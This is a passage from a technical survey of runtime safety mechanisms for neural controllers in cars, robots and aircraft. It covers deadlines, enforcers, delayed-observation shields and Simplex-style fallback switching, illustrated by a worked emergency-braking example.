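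Their emergency braking example combines a lidar reading every 50 ms with a radar reading every 100 ms, and the brakes have a deadline of 50 ms. The controller waits up to 50 ms when both readings are due, and doesn't wait when only the lidar reading is due. If a radar reading is missing, the controller waits the whole 50 ms, so the braking reaction starts too late and triggers its violation handler. An engineer should either choose a shorter wait or make sure that the handler also brakes.

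Programs can also allow for a slow network by giving its output a later timestamp than its input. *Exploration of Approaches for Robustness and Safety* (Quiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that must stop when a vision system detects a person or when someone presses an emergency button. The button has a deadline of 3 ms. Messages from the vision system get a timestamp 10 ms later than the image they are based on, so the arm can respond to the button without waiting for image processing to finish. If the vision system takes more than 10 ms, the program can treat this as a fault.

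### Logical and temporal enforcers

*Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, combines two enforcers. A *logical enforcer*, much like the car's stopping rule, replaces unsafe outputs. A *temporal enforcer* is a short piece of verified code that sends a safe default command just before the deadline if the main program hasn't produced an output.

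The operating system gives the main program up to C milliseconds of processor time per period and reserves another E milliseconds for the temporal enforcer. When the program uses up its C milliseconds, the system pauses it and runs the enforcer. This works even if the program is stuck in an infinite loop, and it keeps the program from delaying other tasks.

Engineers can check in advance that all the tasks on a processor will meet their deadlines. One common scheduling method gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods. Under this method, every task meets its deadline if the budgets, each divided by its task's period, add up to no more than about 0.69. If the car's policy gets 40 ms and its enforcer 2 ms in every 100 ms tick, they use 0.42 of the processor, which leaves 0.27 for other tasks within that limit.

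De Niza and colleagues tested the method on a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. They had a person fly it with a game controller, which they considered as unpredictable as a learned policy. The drone's default command was to hover. The logical enforcer checked each command by running an SMT solver during the flight, and they could not find a guaranteed upper bound on the solver's running time. Sometimes the solver took too long, and the temporal enforcer kept the drone inside the fence. The paper does not report how often this happened, but the experiment shows that a safety check can also miss its deadline. The car's rule needs only a few arithmetic operations, so its running time is much easier to bound.

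The budget counts time on the main processor. If the policy runs on a graphics processor while the main program sleeps, the program may use hardly any of its budget. A temporal enforcer for such a policy would therefore need a timer that measures physical time.

The mechanisms respond differently to a network that misses its deadline:

| Mechanism | Network finishes late | Network never finishes |
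| --- | --- | --- |
| `exec` inside `abort` | Default command at the deadline | Default command at the deadline |
| Lingua Franca deadline | Handler runs when the late answer arrives | Handler never runs |
| Lingua Franca maxwait | Program continues at the limit; another handler deals with the late answer | Program continues at the limit |
| Temporal enforcer | Default command just before the deadline | Default command just before the deadline |

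### Deterministic order in ROS 2

Many robots run on ROS 2, a system that connects software components through messages. Each message triggers a function called a *callback*. The order of the callbacks depends on when messages arrive, so two runs with the same sensor data can behave differently. In earlier work on an autonomous driving system built on ROS 2, researchers found that a car told to stop and then reverse might process the "reverse" message first.

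*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automatically converts ROS 2 programs to Lingua Franca. The tool extracts the components and their connections from the source code and generates a Lingua Franca program that calls the original callbacks, unchanged, in a fixed order.

Teper and colleagues tested the tool on a 24-component benchmark that imitates the structure of Autoware, an open-source driving system. One component, the planner, receives six types of message, and they compared the order of every pair of types over 20 runs of 60 seconds. Under ordinary ROS 2, how often one type came before the other varied by more than ten percentage points between runs for 12 of the 15 pairs. For three pairs, the usual order reversed between runs. With Lingua Franca, the order was the same in every run.

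The effect on delays was mixed. These are the times from a lidar reading to the resulting control signal:

| | Ordinary ROS 2 | Lingua Franca |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average per run, after the first 5 seconds | 2.8 to 87.4 ms | 100.8 to 100.9 ms |
| Longest delay, after the first 5 seconds | 101.8 ms | 102.1 ms |
| Longest delay, including the first 5 seconds | 1,455.1 ms | 102.1 ms |

Lingua Franca removed the very long delays at start-up, but afterwards its average delay was longer than in any run of ordinary ROS 2. The lidar and the planner each run on a 100 ms timer. In the converted program, both timers fire at the same logical instant, so each lidar reading arrives just after the planner runs and waits almost 100 ms for the next run. In ordinary ROS 2, the gap between the timers depends on when each component starts. Lingua Franca allows a fixed offset between timers, so an engineer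 could run the planner a few milliseconds after the lidar and probably avoid most of the wait.

In a smaller test, two messages travelled to the same component by different routes, each with a random computing time of up to 10 ms. One arrived first in 49% of cases under ordinary ROS 2, but the converted program always processed them in the same order. Adding a fixed logical delay of 20 ms to both routes reduced the standard deviation of the total delay from about 2.4 ms to under 0.1 ms, but made the typical delay longer.

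The benchmark's callbacks each did about 0.2 ms of arithmetic, so the results are weak evidence about large neural networks. A callback that waits for an answer from another component would stall logical time for the whole system, and the tool does not convert programs that do this. The policy's answer therefore has to come back through a separate callback, much as `exec` has a separate return signal.

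### A late answer is also an old one

A network calculates its answer from the observation it received when it started running. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 34 m, and the network proposes +2 m/s². The stopping rule requires 27.5 m, so the proposal would be safe if it arrived immediately. If the network takes four ticks and the car keeps a constant speed, the gap will be 26 m when the answer arrives. At that distance, the rule requires braking at about 4 m/s².

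The wrapper therefore has to keep checking the proposal against current readings for as long as it uses it, as the lower branch of the Esterel program does. With these repeated checks, the original stopping rule is still enough.

The required gap grows if the wrapper can't intervene in every tick, for example because it hands the engine a command for several ticks at once. If an acceleration a stays in force for k ticks, the rule becomes

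g ≥ vkT + a(kT)²/2 + (v + akT)²/(2b).

With k = 4 and a = +2 m/s², a car that starts at 20 m/s covers 8.16 m in those ticks and reaches 20.8 m/s. It then needs 27.04 m to stop, so the required gap rises from 27.5 m to 35.2 m.

A proposal can also become outdated for reasons unrelated to distance. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that decides to restart a conveyor belt. While the model is computing, an operator pauses the belt to clear a jam. The restart command is still well formed when it arrives, but it is now dangerous. They call this the *execution gap*.

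In their system, each command includes a validity period and assumptions about the plant, and the system rechecks both just before release. In experiments, checking a copy of the plant's state always left a short interval in which a pause could go unnoticed. Depending on the setup, the check missed pauses that came from a few milliseconds to more than 100 ms after the command was submitted. Only a check inside the controller that owned the state, in the same cycle that carried out the command, closed the interval.

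The car's wrapper can do the same for states it stores itself, such as whether the driver has taken over, but not for the distance to the obstacle, because it gets that distance only from sensor readings, which are already slightly old.

A state can change and change back while the network is computing. For example, the driver may take over and return control before the network's answer arrives. The wrapper is then in automatic mode again, but the answer responds to a request made before the driver intervened. D'Agati and colleagues handle such cases with version numbers. The wrapper could count the driver's interventions, attach the count to each request, and reject any answer whose count is out of date.

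The version number must not cover too much. In tests by D'Agati and colleagues, a single number for the whole plant sometimes caused the system to reject every valid command because of unrelated changes. In the car, a version number that changed with every new distance reading would have the same effect. For continuously changing values, they found that it worked better to change the number only when a stated condition, such as "the gap is at least 30 m", became true or false.

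### Robots that plan several actions ahead

Robots driven by large models often use *asynchronous inference*, in which the robot carries out one sequence of actions from the model while the model computes the next. The driving model AutoMoT uses a related arrangement when its slower reasoning part runs separately.

Suppose a car's model receives an observation in tick 0 and returns ten accelerations, meant for ticks 0 to 9. If they arrive in tick 4, the first four are out of date. The car should skip those and begin with the fifth, since starting with the first would make every action four ticks late.

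The sequence must also last until the next one arrives. If the model takes L ticks to produce each sequence and starts again as soon as it finishes, the sequence has to cover 2L ticks. A model that takes 717 ms delivers a sequence every eight ticks, so it has to plan 16 ticks ahead. The last action the car uses from each sequence is based on an observation from 1.5 seconds earlier, and a car travelling at 20 m/s moves 30 m in that time.

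The new sequence may not continue smoothly from the old one. If the car is braking gently under the old sequence and the new one begins by accelerating, the passengers feel a jolt. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the model the actions the car will carry out before the new sequence arrives, so that the model plans from the point where those actions end.

None of this weakens the safety proof if the wrapper treats each action as a new proposal and checks it in the tick when the car would carry it out. But if the wrapper approves a block of ten actions and can't change them afterwards, it must allow for a full second of acceleration, so the required gap at 20 m/s is 51.25 m.

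### Shields for delayed observations

So far, the wrapper has had current readings even when the network was slow. If the wrapper's readings are late, it has to check whether an action is safe without access to the car's current state.

The wrapper stores the commands it has sent since the last reading. Suppose the newest reading is three ticks old and shows a gap of 34 m at 20 m/s. If the car has kept a constant speed since then, the gap is now 28 m, and the wrapper can accept a proposal of +2 m/s². If the car has been accelerating at 2 m/s², the gap is 27.9 m and the speed is 20.6 m/s. The same proposal would then require a gap of 29.1 m, so the wrapper has to reject it. A wrapper that didn't store its recent commands would always have to allow for that acceleration and require a gap of 35.2 m in the old reading.

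Prediction is harder when the other object can move. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano et al., 2023) presents shields for this case. With a delay of δ steps, the shield has to choose each action as if it were deciding δ steps in advance. It stores the last δ actions and considers every state the system could have reached since the last observation. It allows a new action only if the controller can still win the safety game from all of those states.

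The algorithm first solves the game without a delay, then with a delay of one step, two steps and so on. Any state lost with a short delay is also lost with a longer one, so the algorithm can remove it before continuing. In the worst case, the computation still grows exponentially with the delay.

When the shield has to replace an action, it rates each safe alternative by its average quality over the possible current states. One measure of quality is the smallest number of steps from a state to an unsafe one. Another is the longest delay under which the state would still be winning. Both led to similar results, but the number of steps took less computation.

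Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driving program. In one scenario, two cars approached a junction with no traffic lights, and the shield had to prevent a collision whatever the other car did. In another, the car had to slow down for pedestrians. Each step lasted half a second, and the delays ranged from zero to three steps. The shields prevented collisions in every junction scenario tested. In the pedestrian tests, the car never broke the rule, but the system occasionally reached a state for which the shield had no allowed action, because the game used rounded distances and speeds. The guarantee doesn't cover those states.

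They also tested a robot that collected treasures in a grid world while a child chased it. The robot had to avoid touching the child. The table shows the results for shields that used the number of steps to an unsafe state, along with the time needed to compute the pedestrian shield:

| Delay (steps) | Treasures collected | Interventions in 2,000 steps | Time to compute the pedestrian shield (s) |
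| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 | 9 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 | 34 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 | 119 |

A delay of three steps reduced the number of treasures the robot collected by more than a third, because the shield kept it further from the child's last known position. In CARLA, the shields made the car brake earlier as the delay grew. They also switched on and off repeatedly, because the worst case they prepared for often didn't happen.

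Shorter ticks make the computation harder because the same delay spans more of them. Three steps in CARLA last 1.5 seconds, or 15 of the car's 100 ms ticks. The method also needs a known maximum delay. Engineers may be able to establish one for a sensor or a data bus, but a large network has none unless the wrapper imposes a deadline.

### Attacks that slow the network

An attacker can exploit a network's variable running time. If a network skips layers for easy images, the attacker can present an image that makes it use all of them. If a model generates text before it acts, a sign or message in view might lead it to write a much longer answer. An attacker with access to the same graphics processor could overload the processor. The network's eventual proposal may still be sensible, so checking only the output wouldn't detect the attack.

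If the wrapper waits for the network, the attack threatens safety directly. For example, if the last command was +2 m/s² and the network's output arrives a second late, a car at 20 m/s travels another 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s before it receives a new command.

With a deadline and a check in every tick, the same attack can only stop the car from getting useful proposals. The wrapper falls back on −3 m/s², and the car stops after about 67 m, or sooner if the stopping rule requires harder braking. An attacker could also slow the network so that each answer arrives just before its deadline and is as old as the wrapper allows. The car might then drive badly, but the stopping rule would still hold because it doesn't depend on the proposal's age.

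This protection works only if the attack can't also slow the wrapper. If the wrapper and the network share a processor or memory, a heavy load on the network could make the wrapper miss its ticks. The distance readings must not depend on the attacked hardware either. If the overloaded graphics processor also estimates distance from camera images, the wrapper would check proposals against old readings.

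Losing the network can still be dangerous, since a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. Braking at a constant 3 m/s² is enough on an empty road with one obstacle, but a car in traffic needs a fallback controller that can choose where and how to stop.

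## Handing control to a verified fallback controller

An enforcer corrects one command at a time, which is enough when a car only needs to brake harder. In fast traffic, the car may need a whole manoeuvre, such as slowing gently, moving to the hard shoulder and stopping. The *Simplex architecture* gives a second controller full control until the danger has passed. Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1994 as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

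A Simplex system consists of the policy, a fallback controller and a *decision module*. The policy controls the plant most of the time and does not need to be verified. The fallback controller is verified, but usually slower or more cautious. At regular intervals, the decision module checks the plant's state and chooses which controller's commands to apply.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a case from May 2016 in which the primary controller was a human pilot rather than a neural policy. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash and, regardless of why the pilot had stopped flying, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the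 ground.

Some designs blend the two controllers' commands instead of switching between them. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) points out that conflicting commands can then cancel each other. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging the commands steers the vehicle straight at it.

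### The recoverable set and the switching condition

The decision module has to switch while the fallback controller can still keep the plant safe. The states from which the fallback controller can do this form the *recoverable set* R.

R depends on the fallback controller. Suppose the car's fallback always brakes at 3 m/s², to protect the vehicles behind. A driver behind is travelling at the same speed of 20 m/s, reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 m/s². That driver needs a gap of 20 m if the car brakes at 8 m/s², but only 2.4 m if it brakes at 3 m/s². With this fallback, R contains the states with g ≥ v²/6, where g is again the gap to a point just in front of the obstacle. At 20 m/s, g must be at least 66.7 m, although the brakes could stop the car in 25 m.

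The state must still be in R after the policy's next action. At 20 m/s with a gap of 67 m, the fallback can still stop the car in time. But if the policy accelerates at 2 m/s² for one more tick, the gap shrinks to 65 m and the fallback needs 68 m to stop.

Let Δ be the time between two decisions, and let Reach(x, Δ) be the set of states that the plant can reach from state x within that time, under any commands the policy may send. The policy may keep control only if

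Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R.

The proof is a short induction. The plant starts in R. If the condition holds, the plant will still be in R at the next decision, whatever the policy does until then. If the condition fails, the fallback takes over immediately, while the plant is still in R, and keeps it safe from then on.

The car's worst command is +2 m/s². With Δ = 0.1 s, the condition becomes

g ≥ 0.1v + 0.01 + (v + 0.2)²/6,

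which is 70.02 m at 20 m/s. A decision module that can read the policy's proposal only has to consider the state that this proposal leads to, as the enforcer's stopping rule does.

### The switching logic as a program

The decision module is a single Lustre node. The input `fb` is the fallback's command, and `fresh` is true if the policy has met its deadline. The proposal `a` has already passed the range check.

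```
node Decide(g, v, a, fb: real; fresh: bool)
returns (cmd: real; fallback: bool);
var need: real; must, may: bool;
let
  need = 0.1*v + 0.01 + (v + 0.2)*(v + 0.2)/6.0;
  must = not fresh or not (g >= need);
  may  = fresh and g >= need + 10.0;
  fallback = must or ((true -> pre fallback) and not may);
  cmd = if fallback then fb else a;
tel
```

The fallback takes over when `must` is true and keeps control until `may` is true. At start-up, the fallback drives unless there is plenty of room. The code tests `not (g >= need)` rather than `g < need` so that a NaN reading also triggers the fallback.

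A model checker can prove properties of this logic for every sequence of inputs. For example, it can prove that the policy's command never reaches the brakes when the gap is below `need` or the policy is late, and that the policy never regains control until `may` is true.

These proofs do not show that `need` is the right formula. To show that, an engineer has to prove two facts about the car's motion: a car with a gap of at least `need` is still in R one tick later, and the fallback never lets it leave R. Both proofs take a few lines of algebra here. For a robot with more complicated dynamics, engineers use *reachability analysis*, which computes a set that contains every possible trajectory.

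### Switching back without oscillating

The extra 10 m in `may` prevents the two controllers from alternating rapidly. Suppose the program returned control as soon as the gap reached `need`, and the policy always proposed +2 m/s². At 20 m/s with a gap of 70 m, the fallback takes over and brakes for one tick. The car is now slower and needs less room, so the policy gets control back and accelerates. One tick later the fallback takes over again. The passengers feel −3, +2 and −3 m/s² within three tenths of a second.

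A stricter threshold for returning than for leaving is called *hysteresis*. With the extra 10 m, the car in this example stops and waits until the obstacle moves away. Control could still alternate if the policy keeps missing its deadline, so a real program should also require several on-time answers in a row before returning control to it.

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *SOTER*, give general conditions for switching safely in both directions. SOTER is a programming language for robots. The engineer declares a policy, a fallback controller and a safety requirement, and the compiler generates the decision module. The method uses a safe set S and a smaller set S′ inside it, in which the policy may regain control. The conditions are:

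- The decision module runs every Δ. The policy and the fallback run at least that often, and both control the same outputs.
- Under the fallback, a plant in S never leaves S.
- From every state in S, the fallback eventually brings the plant into S′ and keeps it there for at least Δ.
- From every state in S′, no sequence of commands can take the plant out of S within 2Δ.

The decision module switches to the fallback when some sequence of commands could take the plant out of S within 2Δ, and switches back to the policy when the plant is in S′. Desai and colleagues prove that the plant never leaves S under this rule. After a switch back, the policy keeps control for at least Δ.

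The look-ahead is 2Δ because SOTER's components are separate periodic processes. The fallback may have run just before the switch, and its next command can then arrive as much as Δ later. A synchronous program can compute the decision and the fallback's command in the same tick, so a look-ahead of Δ is enough. At 20 m/s, the car's required gap is 70.0 m with a look-ahead of Δ and 73.4 m with 2Δ.

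The condition that the fallback eventually reaches S′ guarantees only that the policy will drive again, and the safety proof does not need it. A fallback that can only brake does not satisfy this condition, because once the car has stopped right in front of the obstacle, handing control back is never safe unless the obstacle moves. To satisfy it, the fallback would have to be able to reverse or drive around the obstacle.

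Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a surveillance drone. The drone flew a short course in 10 seconds with the unprotected policy, 14 seconds with SOTER and 24 seconds with the fallback alone, but the unprotected policy could collide with obstacles. A separate module landed the drone when the remaining battery charge, minus the most that any commands could use in 2Δ, fell below the charge needed to land from the greatest height. It returned control only when the battery was at least 85% full. The tests assumed known, stationary obstacles, no wind and accurate estimates of the drone's position.

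### Neural networks on aircraft

Certification rules for aircraft software require evidence that a program has no unintended functions. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) explains that this evidence is difficult to produce for neural networks because nothing in a network's code can be traced to a requirement. Cofer, of the avionics company Collins Aerospace, proposes putting the network inside an architecture that keeps unexpected behavior from affecting safety.

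In the demonstration, a neural network estimates the position of the runway's centre line from camera images, and this estimate guides the steering of a taxiing aircraft. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the line, one from GPS velocity, one from conventional line detection in the camera images, and one from measured accelerations. A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence.

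A contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, based partly on where the aircraft would come to rest if it stopped now. SLOW shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. This avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway, which are also hazardous. The developers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs of correctness, and used AGREE to check the contracts between components.

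To provoke failures, they trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and then had it taxi at four in the afternoon. They trained another on afternoon images and had it taxi at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's presentation doesn't give the number of runs or interventions, so these examples show that the design can work but not how reliably.

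*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later demonstration of collision avoidance, in which a test aircraft encountered a second aircraft acting as the intruder. A neural planner and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The system predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether each route keeps them far enough apart, and selects one. The scenarios included different encounter angles, a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network. The presentation gives no success rates for this demonstration either.

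A separate check with Marabou, a neural network verifier, found unintended behaviour in a Boeing collision-avoidance network. When an oncoming intruder was at the minimum distance, the network did not turn the aircraft away. A decision module could catch a mistake like this during flight, but only if it acts while the backup route is still safe.

### A pendulum and a rover

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about two smaller systems, first described in a 2025 preprint. Each system runs on a single computer, which a *hypervisor*, a program that separates virtual machines, divides into two isolated halves. One half runs the neural network. The other runs the fallback controller and the decision module, and only that half can access the motors and the sensors that the decision module relies on.

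The first system balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The policy is a network with 769 parameters, and the fallback is a standard linear controller. Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable set by an ellipsoid. They combined the two angles and their speeds into a vector x, and computed a matrix P such that the fallback should be able to recover from any state with

xᵀPx < 1.

The decision module runs every 2 ms and switches to the fallback when this number reaches 1. It returns control to the network when the number falls below 0.1. It also switches to the fallback if the network's output is out of date. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, it started to lose its balance under the network's control, the fallback restored its balance, and the network resumed control.

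This design does not fully satisfy the switching condition, because it checks the current state rather than the states reachable before the next decision. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they never saw a failure in their experiments. They also sampled the ellipsoid's boundary in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no unrecoverable states, which is good evidence for the design but not a proof.

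The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor about 20 m long. The decision module uses lidar distances to define three zones. In the outer two, it limits the speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and in the innermost it stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. Because the wheels slip on the floor, Nesti and colleagues set these limits by experiment. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the decision module issued a stop command within one 100 ms period.

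Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, raising their maximum from 1 m/s to 2 m/s. The zones limited the speed in the curves, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop. But they had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false alarms in a corridor 2 m wide. They justify the small size partly by the network's 1 m/s limit, which the attack removed, so the safety argument for side-wall collisions still depends on the network.

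### Several fallback controllers

Jäger and colleagues try to enlarge the recoverable set by using two fallbacks. Their robot drives on pavements, as a parcel-delivery robot might, and must stay within 1 m of its path. One fallback drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more situations, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers faster.

Computing in advance where each fallback can recover, separately for different path curvatures, took about 100 minutes per controller configuration on a laptop. While the robot drives, the decision module predicts the state that the policy's command would lead to. If at least one fallback can recover from that state on the path ahead, the policy keeps control. Otherwise, the last fallback that passed this test takes over. During recovery, the system may move to a faster fallback but never to a slower one, which limits the number of switches.

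In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, predicting one 50 ms step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m in all 4,000 runs. With both fallbacks available, the policy kept control until the robot was 0.44 m from the path on average, a modest improvement over the 0.41 and 0.39 m with each fallback alone.

The proof did not carry over to more realistic conditions. These are the largest deviations from the path when Jäger and colleagues injected steering faults:

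| Prediction horizon | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

Only the longest horizon kept the real robot within 1 m in every test. With a ten-step horizon, each fallback was safe on its own, but the combination exceeded the limit three times, when the system switched to the faster fallback in the middle of a recovery. Switching between two individually safe fallbacks is therefore not always safe.

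The robot also followed an urban route with a neural policy that had learned from a human driver. With a horizon of 12 steps, it stayed within 0.42 m of the path in three runs, with about one intervention per run. The longer horizon came from testing, and Jäger and colleagues suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model so that the proof can determine the horizon instead.

### Why the decision module needs its own timing proof

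The switching condition assumes that a decision comes every Δ and that the fallback then runs on time. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 70.1 m, so the policy may keep control. If the decision module misses the next tick and the policy accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout, the gap after two ticks is 66.1 m and the speed is 20.4 m/s. The fallback needs 69.4 m to stop from that speed, which is more than the remaining gap.

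Delays like this caused crashes in SOTER's longest test, which covered about 1,500 km in 104 hours of simulated flight. The policy was in control more than 96% of the time, and fallback controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone still crashed 34 times, or about once every three hours. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the fallback had not run in time. The software used ordinary operating-system timers, and Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes.

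The decision module that Jäger and colleagues built took an average of 0.0281 ms on the real robot, but its slowest run took 4.1303 ms, about 147 times as long. That is only 8% of the 50 ms period, but it is the maximum measured over 81,749 decisions, a little over an hour of driving, and not a proven bound. They call for a formal timing analysis to explain the gap.

An engineer therefore has to show that

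C_read + C_decide + C_fallback + C_send ≤ Δ,

where each C is a proven worst-case execution time. The policy's own computing time does not appear, provided that the policy cannot slow down the processor or the memory that the other parts use. The `Decide` node reads `fb` in every tick, so the fallback runs even while the policy is driving. This wastes a little computing time, but it means that a switch adds no sudden load. If the fallback stores earlier readings, they are also up to date when it takes over.

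The pendulum shows why it helps to separate the two kinds of timing. The full round trip, including the neural network, took up to 3.976 ms of the 4 ms control period, leaving 24 microseconds to spare. If the network is late, the decision module can detect this and switch to the fallback controller. Reading the sensors, exchanging data with the network's half of the computer, and deciding are the steps that have to be on time, and their longest times add up to about 13 microseconds. These are measurements from 10,000 samples, but code this short is a good candidate for a proven bound. The rover would be harder to analyse because its protected half also runs Linux.

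### When no simple action is safe

The design assumes that some simple controller can always keep the plant safe. Cofer questions whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. Stopping is a possible fallback for an aircraft that is taxiing, but not for one in flight. During take-off, braking becomes dangerous once the remaining runway is too short. Hobbs and colleagues also accept that a run-time override is sometimes inappropriate.

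One reply is that staying safe is usually simpler than doing the task well. The F-16's rescue system only had to level the wings and climb, not fly the training mission. This argument works well when the danger has a standard escape, but it is less convincing for a car in dense traffic. Stopping safely there may require changing lanes, and a fallback that can change lanes has to predict other drivers.

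Engineers can also keep the policy away from states in which only a complicated manoeuvre would help, but this reduces performance. If the fallback needs a gap of about 70 m at 20 m/s, the policy might hardly ever drive in heavy traffic. Adding more fallbacks lets the policy drive in some of the excluded states, but each fallback and each switch between fallbacks needs its own analysis.

When every option does some harm, the system needs a ranking of those harms. NASA researchers working on small drones combined several monitors, including ones for ground collisions, flight boundaries and forced landings. They set rules for when safety takes priority over the mission, and when protecting human life takes priority over saving the vehicle. A drone that can't reach its landing site might then ditch in a river rather than risk hitting people. The rules can be verified, but this guarantees only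 that the system will choose the lesser harm, not that it will avoid harm altogether. People also have to agree on the ranking in advance.

Some tasks may still require the plant to enter states from which no verified controller can recover. The decision module can keep the plant out of those states, but then the system can't do the task. If engineers allow the plant to enter them, safety there depends on the policy, and they need separate evidence that the policy is reliable in those states.

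## Where the proof depends on sensors and a model of the world

The stopping rule and the switching condition both use the reported gap and speed, which may be wrong. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s with a true gap of 25 m, but the sensor reports 30 m. The wrapper accepts a proposal of +2 m/s² because the car would need only 27.5 m to accelerate for one tick and then brake to a stop. One tick later, the obstacle is 22.99 m away and the car needs 25.5 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle. The wrapper has followed its rule exactly, and every proof about its code is still valid.

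### Logical state and physical state

Even with perfect sensors, the state in the program can differ from the state of the machine. Sirjani, Khamespanah and Lee, in *Model Checking Software in Cyberphysical Systems*, describe a train whose door must stay locked whenever the train is moving. When the driver presses a button, a controller sends "lock" to the door and "move" to the train in the same tick. A synchronous model records the state only at the end of each tick, when the door is locked and the train is moving. The model never contains a moving train with an unlocked door, so this safety property is easy to prove.

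If the door and the train have separate processors connected by a network, the train may start moving before the "lock" message reaches the door. This dangerous state lasts as long as the network delay, but the proof does not account for it because it lasts for zero time in the model.

According to Sirjani and colleagues, the proof carries over if the physical environment can observe only states that last for more than zero logical time. Programmable logic controllers, which run much industrial machinery, meet this condition. The program writes its commands to a buffer during a cycle, and the hardware passes them to the motors only after the cycle ends. The car's wrapper can do the same if it runs on one processor and sends a single acceleration command at the end of each tick. This is harder if separate computers control the engine and the brakes.

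The alternative is a more detailed model that treats each step inside a tick as a separate state. When Sirjani and colleagues built one for the train, their model checker found the unsafe state. They then delayed "move" and "unlock" by 100 ms, and the model checker found another error. Suppose the driver asks the train to leave at 0 ms and cancels at 50 ms:

| Logical time | Message |
| --- | --- |
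| 0 ms | Lock the door |
| 50 ms | Stop the train |
| 100 ms | Move the train |
| 150 ms | Unlock the door |

The "stop" message overtakes the "move" message, and the door unlocks while the train is moving. Adjusting the timestamps does not solve this, because the program sets no minimum time between the driver's requests.

A later timestamp does not guarantee a later physical event either. The 100 ms delay is useful only if the bolt closes within 100 ms. Similarly, the car's stopping rule assumes full braking from the start of the tick. If the brakes take 200 ms to respond, a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m in the meantime, and the rule has to include that distance.

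### Wrong readings, wrong physics and missing hazards

A car can crash despite a valid proof because a sensor reading is wrong, because the car doesn't move as the model predicts, or because the proved property leaves out the hazard. These causes need different fixes. For example, a better sensor doesn't help if the property leaves out the hazard.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) gives measured error rates for TaxiNet, a network that estimates from camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. In a test on 11,108 images, when the aircraft was within 2.7 m of the line, the network placed it in the correct band 96.2% of the time. When the aircraft was further to the left, the network still reported the central band 68.1% of the time. In that case, a steering rule that is correct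 for every reported position would usually steer as if the aircraft were near the line.

The other two failures both appear in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), which examines the same highway case study as the experiment by Bombarda and colleagues. Prebet and colleagues proved that a car following another in a single lane never hits it, however long the trip lasts. Let w be the speed of the vehicle in front and c its strongest braking. Let b be the weakest braking that the car can count on, and T the longest time between two decisions. Unless the car would stop within T, the controller may choose an acceleration a above −b if

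g + w²/(2c) > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

For a stationary vehicle, w = 0 and this is the car's stopping rule, except that the gap has to be strictly larger.

The case study's simulator did not match its written specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore got a new target of 15 m/s and sped up. If a wrapper relied on this command in an emergency, such a car would accelerate towards the vehicle in front. Prebet and colleagues switched to a simulator setting that controls acceleration directly and trained a new network.

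In one test of this network, the vehicle in front made an emergency stop while the car could use only the weakest braking in the specification. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all of which started from states where a crash was avoidable. In training, the vehicles in front had rarely braked hard and the car had always had its strongest brakes. A monitor and a shield derived from the proof each reduced crashes to zero. The proof covers any braking strength and reaction time within its bounds, including conditions that the network had not learned to handle.

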